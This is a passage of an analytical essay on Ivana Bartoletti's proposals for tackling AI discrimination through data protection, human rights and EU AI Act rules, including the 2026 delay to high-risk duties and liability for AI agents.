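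Data protection law offers another route, because it requires organisations to process personal data fairly. Bartoletti and Xenidis find two senses of "fairness" in it. The first is procedural and means that people can find out how a system uses their data. Italy's highest court applied this idea in 2021 when it held that consent is invalid if the algorithm is not transparent, since people can't agree to something they don't understand. The second protects the weaker party. France's Conseil d'État, for example, said that a search engine should rank results in good faith and not manipulate them against its users' interests. Neither sense guarantees equal results. A bank could explain its scoring rule clearly, apply it in good faith, and still approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other.

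Bartoletti and Xenidis also find Article 22 of the GDPR hard to use, partly because it covers only "solely" automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that the court ruled in the SCHUFA case that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if it plays an important role in the bank's final answer. A lender can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on the score.

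Trade secrets are another barrier, because a company may refuse to let outsiders examine its algorithm. Bartoletti and Xenidis mention that secure multi-party computation may one day let an auditor test a system without seeing its code, but they say this is still a long way off. Their statement that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation is now out of date. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a regulator or court must weigh any claim of trade secrecy.

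Bartoletti and Xenidis did not expect the EU AI Act, then still a draft, to fill these gaps. The draft treated AI systems much like other products. It sorted them by the risk of their use and set requirements for the riskiest, but it gave victims no way to complain, required no human rights impact assessment and contained no duty to promote equality. The Council of Europe was planning a treaty that would also take account of risk, but would start from human rights, concentrate on the public sector and be open to countries outside Europe. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addressed two of the criticisms of the draft by adding a right to complain to a regulator and, for some uses, an assessment of fundamental rights.

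On this account, stricter enforcement of existing law would not be enough. A well-funded regulator could win more cases like the Finnish one, but it could do little for the browser users and would usually act after the harm was done. Bartoletti and Xenidis therefore want the law to require action before anyone complains.

### Moving the burden from victims to organisations

The legal basis for this is the positive obligation, a state's duty to act to protect a right, beyond its duty not to violate it. Article 14 requires states to "secure" rights without discrimination, and *Demarcating the Margin*, an article on these duties, argues that the word suggests an effort to achieve something. To meet such a duty, a state would have to pass laws requiring AI providers and users to take reasonable steps against discrimination.

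The most important of these laws would change the rules of evidence. Bartoletti and Xenidis argue that bias is so common in algorithmic systems that any organisation should foresee it, and that doing nothing about it is a form of negligence. If the bank in the example had taken no preventive measures, a court would presume that its system was biased. The bank would then have to show that the system complied with discrimination law.

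An organisation could prevent the presumption from arising by showing that it had taken adequate measures, such as an impact assessment, an audit or a certificate. Yet elsewhere in the study, Bartoletti and Xenidis say that audits lack data and common standards, and that nobody has standardised an accountable process for impact assessments. Until that changes, a company could buy a weak audit and shift the burden of proof back to the applicant. The Certificate of Fairness that Bartoletti's network proposed in 2019 had a similar flaw, but the newer proposal is better because a judge would decide whether the measures were adequate.

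A negligence test could also let a careful company with a discriminatory system escape liability that it faces today. A claimant in an indirect discrimination case does not normally have to show that anyone was careless, since an unjustified effect is enough. Bartoletti and Xenidis clearly want to help victims, so they probably mean negligence to be an additional route to liability, but a law based on their proposal would have to say so.

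The Court may not accept such a broad positive obligation. In a background paper for a seminar, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) listed discrimination in AI as a topic and expressly declined to anticipate how it would decide future cases.

The study ends with four groups of recommendations. The first covers prevention, transparency and accountability. Bartoletti and Xenidis want mandatory assessments throughout a system's life, which could determine whether the system may enter the market. They also want organisations to publish statistics on how their systems affect different groups. These requirements would depend on an organisation's size and resources. This approach is modelled on disability law, which requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for a worker but not excessively burdensome ones.

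The second group concerns access to justice. Equality bodies would get the power and money to investigate, for instance by sending a recruitment system matched CVs from majority and minority candidates. Victims could bring collective claims, and an organisation found liable would have to compensate them and remove the discriminatory effect by a deadline. This improves on the network's ten recommendations, which had offered fines but no compensation.

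The third group covers diversity and participation in the AI industry, and includes a requirement that women hold at least half of the highest positions in technology. This fits Bartoletti's complaint in 2020 that women were missing from top positions. But Bartoletti and Xenidis also argue that more diverse teams notice more bias, which is close to the claim about women in coding that had annoyed her in 2020.

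The fourth group covers democratic participation, public awareness and research. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and the groups most affected by AI would help write technical standards, which private bodies now draft with little public involvement. Bartoletti and Xenidis also favour collective bargaining over algorithms at work, to address some of the labour problems that discrimination law can't solve.

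Most of these proposals only "encourage" governments to act. Bartoletti and Xenidis wanted the Council of Europe to prepare a recommendation, which does not bind states, so the binding duties they argued for would take effect only if governments chose to adopt them.

### Is a correction for bias "positive action"?

Bartoletti and Xenidis want governments to make more use of positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group to correct existing inequality, from training programmes to flexible quotas. But a year later, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues warned that describing corrections to algorithms as positive action could make them illegal in the EU.

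The Court of Justice treats preferential treatment as a narrow exception to equal treatment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an individual man could still be chosen on his own merits. An algorithm that automatically lowers the threshold for one group would probably fail this test. The bank that lends to 70 people from each group might also fail, because it chooses ten applicants who will default over ten who would repay.

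Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections do not favour anyone. If recruiters have undervalued women for years, their past decisions are a poor measure of who is qualified, and a model that copies those decisions gives men an unfair advantage. Correcting the measure prevents discrimination, and the strict rules on quotas should not apply to it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reasoned similarly about Breeze, a dating app that recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often. It found that fixing the algorithm would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024), however, the Institute never examined whether Breeze could have justified the original difference.

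This criticism does not undermine most of the 2023 proposals. Weerts and colleagues also want a positive obligation to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with reasonable accommodation as a model. They mainly want lawyers to distinguish prevention from positive action, two ideas that Bartoletti and Xenidis often discuss together.

In practice the two are hard to separate. If a hiring model gives women lower scores, the cause may be recruiters' prejudice, or earlier discrimination may have left women with less relevant experience. A company can't tell which from the data alone, as Weerts and colleagues acknowledge, so it needs outside evidence to know what kind of correction it is making. It may discriminate against women if it corrects too little, or give a rejected man grounds for a legal claim if it corrects too much.

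## Generative AI, company duties and delayed rules, 2023–2026

The 2023 study mostly covered systems that sort people, such as credit scoring and recruitment tools. By then millions of people were also using chatbots and image generators, which can harm someone who has never used them and whom no organisation is assessing. For example, a man can upload a photograph of a woman he knows and ask for a fake nude. Bartoletti still thought companies and governments should carry most of the responsibility, and from 2024 she explained in interviews why users can't carry it.

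### Why AI literacy is not enough

In December 2024, Samaan asked Bartoletti how people could learn to use AI safely when fake videos and disinformation spread so easily. She called AI literacy crucial and wanted schools to teach it. But she said education could not replace companies' responsibility, because there is "too much asymmetry" between one person and a large technology company. She thought it "totally unfair" to tell individuals they are responsible for their own safety online.

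Her argument is strongest where the individual has no choice to make. A well-informed loan applicant still can't see how the bank scores her neighbours. Knowing how image generators work doesn't protect a person from a stranger who uses one on her picture. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because someone who knows that they invent facts can check an answer before relying on it, and it seems reasonable to expect a lawyer or a doctor to do so.

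Even then, a product's design can undermine what its users have learned. In an interview with AI Magazine (2026), Bartoletti criticised companies for giving AI systems human names, voices and emotional cues. She warned that employees may override their own judgement if they trust an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) as they would a knowledgeable colleague. She wants the interaction itself, rather than a disclaimer in the terms and conditions, to show that the user is dealing with a machine. Misplaced trust in AI also matters for Article 22 of the GDPR, because an employee who simply accepts a system's advice has not genuinely reviewed it.

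### Grok and sexual deepfakes

In April 2026 Bartoletti told Patete that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had continued to generate sexualised images of people without their consent, and that this had led to investigations in Britain, in France and at EU level. She said the case had exposed a problem that was already widespread. Deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and "nudify" tools mainly harm women and girls, and some of the victims are children.

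Bartoletti listed many countermeasures, which address different problems. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph, uses an AI generator to undress her, and posts the result. A specific criminal offence gives the police a reason to pursue him. A duty of rapid removal forces the platform to take the picture down, though probably after colleagues have seen it. Watermarks and records of an image's origin would show that AI made it. That is useful against political disinformation but does little for her, since the picture is humiliating even if everyone knows it is fake. Age checks may keep children from using the tool, but they don't protect children whose photographs are uploaded by adults.

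Bartoletti's list also includes a ban on nudify models, which could prevent the picture from being made. But general image generators can do the same thing even if they are not sold for that purpose, and people can run some models on their own computers. A ban would therefore have to cover what general products can do, and would still be hard to enforce against individuals. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, after Bartoletti's proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment added new prohibitions on using AI to generate intimate material without consent.

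Human rights law also provides a stronger basis for claims about deepfakes than for claims about credit scores. In *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had failed in its duty to protect a woman from online abuse that included fake profiles and the publication of intimate photographs. A victim of a deepfake could make a similar argument against a state that did nothing. She wouldn't need to show that an algorithm had treated women worse than men, which claimants usually struggle to prove.

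Bartoletti also told Patete that talking about ethics "remains insufficient" without a shift in power. She wanted more diversity in politics, on the boards of technology companies and among programmers. The Grok case supports her doubts about ethics, since a code of conduct is not much use if a company can release a harmful feature and wait for regulators to react. It is less clear that a more diverse board would solve the problem. Different people would hold the power, but the company would have just as much of it over the women in the photographs, whereas a legal ban limits that power whoever is on the board.

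Another of her examples was AfroféminasGPT, a chatbot that Afro-feminist activists built on anti-racist sources to correct the perspective reflected in mainstream chatbots' answers. Such projects give a community some control over the texts a chatbot draws on. But if AfroféminasGPT is a custom version of ChatGPT, as the name suggests, the activists still depend on a large American company for the model.

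### What became of the 2023 study

Bartoletti and Xenidis had asked the Council of Europe to prepare a recommendation to governments. It gave the drafting to a committee of experts on AI, equality and discrimination, with instructions to base the text on the 2023 study and finish by 2025. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the resulting *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* on 4 March 2026.

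The Recommendation covers AI systems from design to retirement. In its summary, the Council of Europe stresses transparency, explainability, procedural safeguards and remedies, so that people can recognise discrimination and get redress, and also mentions training and independent oversight. All of these were themes of the study. A commissioned study can rarely be traced so directly to a text that governments adopted, though the overlap doesn't prove that Bartoletti and Xenidis are responsible for any particular sentence, since many other people were also asking for transparency and oversight.

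The Recommendation is not binding, so a rejected loan applicant can benefit from the study's proposed presumption of bias only if her country's parliament or courts adopt it. Equality bodies have a similar problem. The Council of Europe's *AI and discrimination* lists guidelines on algorithmic discrimination published for them in 2026. Investigators can learn from guidelines what to look for, but the study also proposed giving equality bodies the power and money to investigate.

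On the same day, the Committee of Ministers adopted a companion Recommendation on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. The Council of Europe describes it as the first international standard on accountability for such violence. It is directly relevant to deepfakes, but it is not binding either.

The Council's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature on 5 September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. Its main duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state can choose whether to apply those duties to other companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. The treaty therefore covers a woman refused benefits by her local authority more clearly than one refused a loan by her bank. The Convention has no court of its own. States must provide remedies under their own law, and a conference of the parties monitors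 how they carry out the treaty. Bartoletti had been calling for binding international rules since 2020. The Convention is the closest governments have come to them, but it leaves states a lot of discretion over the companies she was most worried about.

### The delay to the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that builds such a system must, among other things, examine its data for bias and keep technical records. A bank that uses one to score loan applicants must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

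Six days before that date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission had originally wanted the start date to depend on whether standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text replaced that mechanism with fixed delays.

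There was a reasonable case for waiting. Bartoletti and Xenidis had themselves pointed out that auditors lacked a common standard, and making companies test for fairness before there is an agreed method could produce a lot of paperwork that reveals little about whether their systems are fair. But fixed dates don't guarantee that the standards will be ready in December 2027, and the systems are already in use.

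If a bank refuses a woman a loan in early 2027, she can still rely on the GDPR and equality law and demand an explanation of an automated decision, because the Omnibus left those rights in place. But the AI Act does not yet require the bank to have carried out the assessment that might have prevented the refusal. The delay therefore weakens the duty to act before anyone complains, which is the part of the system Bartoletti and Xenidis most wanted to strengthen.

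The delay may also mean that some lenders never have to meet the new requirements for the models they use now. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that companies put into use before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A later start will therefore probably exempt more systems.

In June 2026, DLA Piper's *Diritto intelligente* (2026) listed other parts of the Act as already in force or about to begin: the bans on certain practices, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties. The Omnibus delayed the protection against biased recruitment software but also added the ban on sexual deepfakes, so it was not simply deregulation.

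Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendment mostly postponed the duties without fixing this. She argues that the EU should have used the opportunity to change them. Someone who takes Bartoletti's approach would worry instead that companies will use the extra time to lobby for such changes.

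Bartoletti was more upbeat about the delay. *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance* (Bartoletti, 2026), published in October 2026, treated the extra time as a chance to build governance "that lasts". According to the summary under its headline, governance and resilience "must outlast shifting deadlines". This is sensible advice for a company, and DLA Piper similarly warned that firms that just wait will reach the new deadlines without having tested for bias and with human oversight that exists only on paper.

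Bartoletti had already told AI Magazine that the first step for organisations is to find out which AI systems they run, who owns them and what decisions they influence, because most don't have a clear picture of this. She admits that this sounds dull, but a bank can't check a scoring model for bias if nobody at head office knows that the mortgage department is using it.

### Advice to companies and demands for law

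Advice of this kind can be compatible with a demand for outside enforcement. A regulator can order a bank to test its model, but someone at the bank has to do the testing. In the AI Magazine interview, Bartoletti called compliance a starting point and argued that companies should build systems that a fully informed person would consider trustworthy. She still wanted legal requirements, having told Patete a month earlier that a feminist approach "enforces impact assessments and independent auditing".

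Her tone has changed, though, since 2019, when she warned against relying on voluntary ethics. Good governance is again largely voluntary until December 2027 for the duties that the EU has postponed, and she presented this as an opportunity. Perhaps she also thinks the delay was a mistake, and chose to tell business readers what they could do about it.

Her remarks at a Wipro event in early 2026 make that a little less likely. Outsourcing Today's *Ivana Bartoletti, Wipro's Global Privacy and AI Governance Officer* (2026) reports that she spoke favourably of the EU's Digital Omnibus initiative, the wider package that included the AI amendment. She said it would reduce the burden of compliance while maintaining the aims of regulation, and could give responsible companies a competitive advantage. Whether the package would maintain those aims was the main point in dispute. It also proposed changes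 to the GDPR, on which much of her approach depends, and privacy campaigners strongly opposed some of them.

The clearest departure is her support for India's mix of soft rules and suggested frameworks, which Aryan (2026) reported in March 2026 in *Technolegal approach of India on AI pragmatic*. She reasoned that AI will change in nature every few years, so nobody can predict where it will end up. She also said that companies and government should share responsibility flexibly, as needed.

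This is hard to reconcile with AUDRi's complaint in 2022 that voluntary codes still largely governed the internet. Her position can be read more consistently, though, because at the New Delhi summit that February she recommended dealing with harms step by step, by checking whether existing law covers a harm and adding soft or hard rules if it doesn't. That is close to the "fitness test" she had proposed in 2020. India also has a data protection law, so she was not suggesting that companies should be free to do as they like. She also said that the AI Act came from a different legal culture. But AI changes just as quickly in Europe as in India, and opponents of European regulation have often made the same argument. If the speed of change justifies soft rules in India, she needs a further reason for binding rules in Europe.

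### Responsibility for AI agents

Bartoletti was much firmer about AI agents. When an agent causes harm, it can be difficult to trace the harm to anyone's decision. She told AI Magazine that the law needs a principle of "non-delegable responsibility". Under this principle, an organisation that deploys an agent could not pass accountability for the agent's actions to the agent itself, another company in the supply chain, or the user who started it.

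A letting agency might use an AI agent to research prospective tenants, write to their former landlords and draw up a shortlist. If the agent left out a man because it had confused him with someone else, under Bartoletti's principle the agency couldn't reply that the software had acted on its own or that an employee had worded the instruction badly. The man would know whom to complain to, which is better than having three companies blame one another.

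The principle covers only "foreseeable consequences". The agency could hardly have predicted this particular confusion, but it could easily have predicted that an agent would sometimes mix people up. If a court asked whether the particular mistake was foreseeable, most victims would lose. Asking whether that general kind of mistake was foreseeable fits better with the 2023 study's argument that organisations should foresee bias because it is so common.

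Agents also make explanations harder. Bartoletti said that they produce outcomes through chains of small decisions that nobody can meaningfully explain one by one, and that governance should assess how a system behaves over time. Such an assessment would help a regulator find out whether an agent regularly rejects applicants from one ethnic group. It would do less for the man who lost the flat, because he needs to know about the mistaken identity, which the agent's overall record wouldn't show. The agency would have to log what the agent looked up, as well as keep statistics on all its decisions.

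### Catastrophic risk

Bartoletti says little about catastrophic risk in her published remarks. In *2 clear and consistent paths toward effective, accelerated AI regulation*, she noted that the AI company Anthropic was worried about AI's destructive power even as it competed with ChatGPT. She listed this worry with job losses, the collection of personal data and misinformation as concerns that had drawn governments' attention. She was reporting the worry, and it would be a stretch to say she shared it.

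She has also returned to the nuclear comparison from her book. According to AI Business' *Wipro Global Chief Privacy Officer on the EU AI Act's Impact*, she explained in a podcast why AI's changing nature makes it more complex to regulate than nuclear energy. This comparison is about regulation, not the likelihood of a disaster.

### Working inside the industry

In 2019, Bartoletti did not want the industry's leaders to define what is ethical. She now works for a company that sells AI services and advises clients on how to govern them, which raises the question of how much her job affects what she recommends.

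She told AI Magazine that she took this route because, although writing and advising governments matter, anyone who wants to change how companies build and use AI has to work inside them, where they make the real decisions. "I wanted to be in that room," she said. She also believes that her corporate and policy work inform each other. This is plausible, and her advice about finding out which systems a company runs probably comes partly from experience. But her explanation addresses what she can achieve inside a company, not how outsiders should judge her when Wipro's interests and the public's differ.

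It isn't clear which way those interests would push her. Her praise for soft regulation in India would suit a company that sells AI, which may prefer light rules, while her support for impact assessments would suit one that sells governance advice, which benefits when the rules are complicated. Either position could be both sincere and convenient. Telecom Live's *DPI success, vast tech talent pool positions India strongly in AI* reports her statement that putting ethics first is rooted in Wipro's values. That statement deserves more caution, because it is the kind of assurance that, in 2019, she thought the public should not have to rely on.

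Liability for agents would be a better test. If a client deploys an agent that Wipro helped to build, the principle of non-delegable responsibility clearly makes the client answerable, but what Wipro would owe is less clear. Bartoletti and Xenidis wrote in 2023 that both the provider of a system and the organisation using it may be to blame. A rule based on that view would sometimes make companies like her employer pay.
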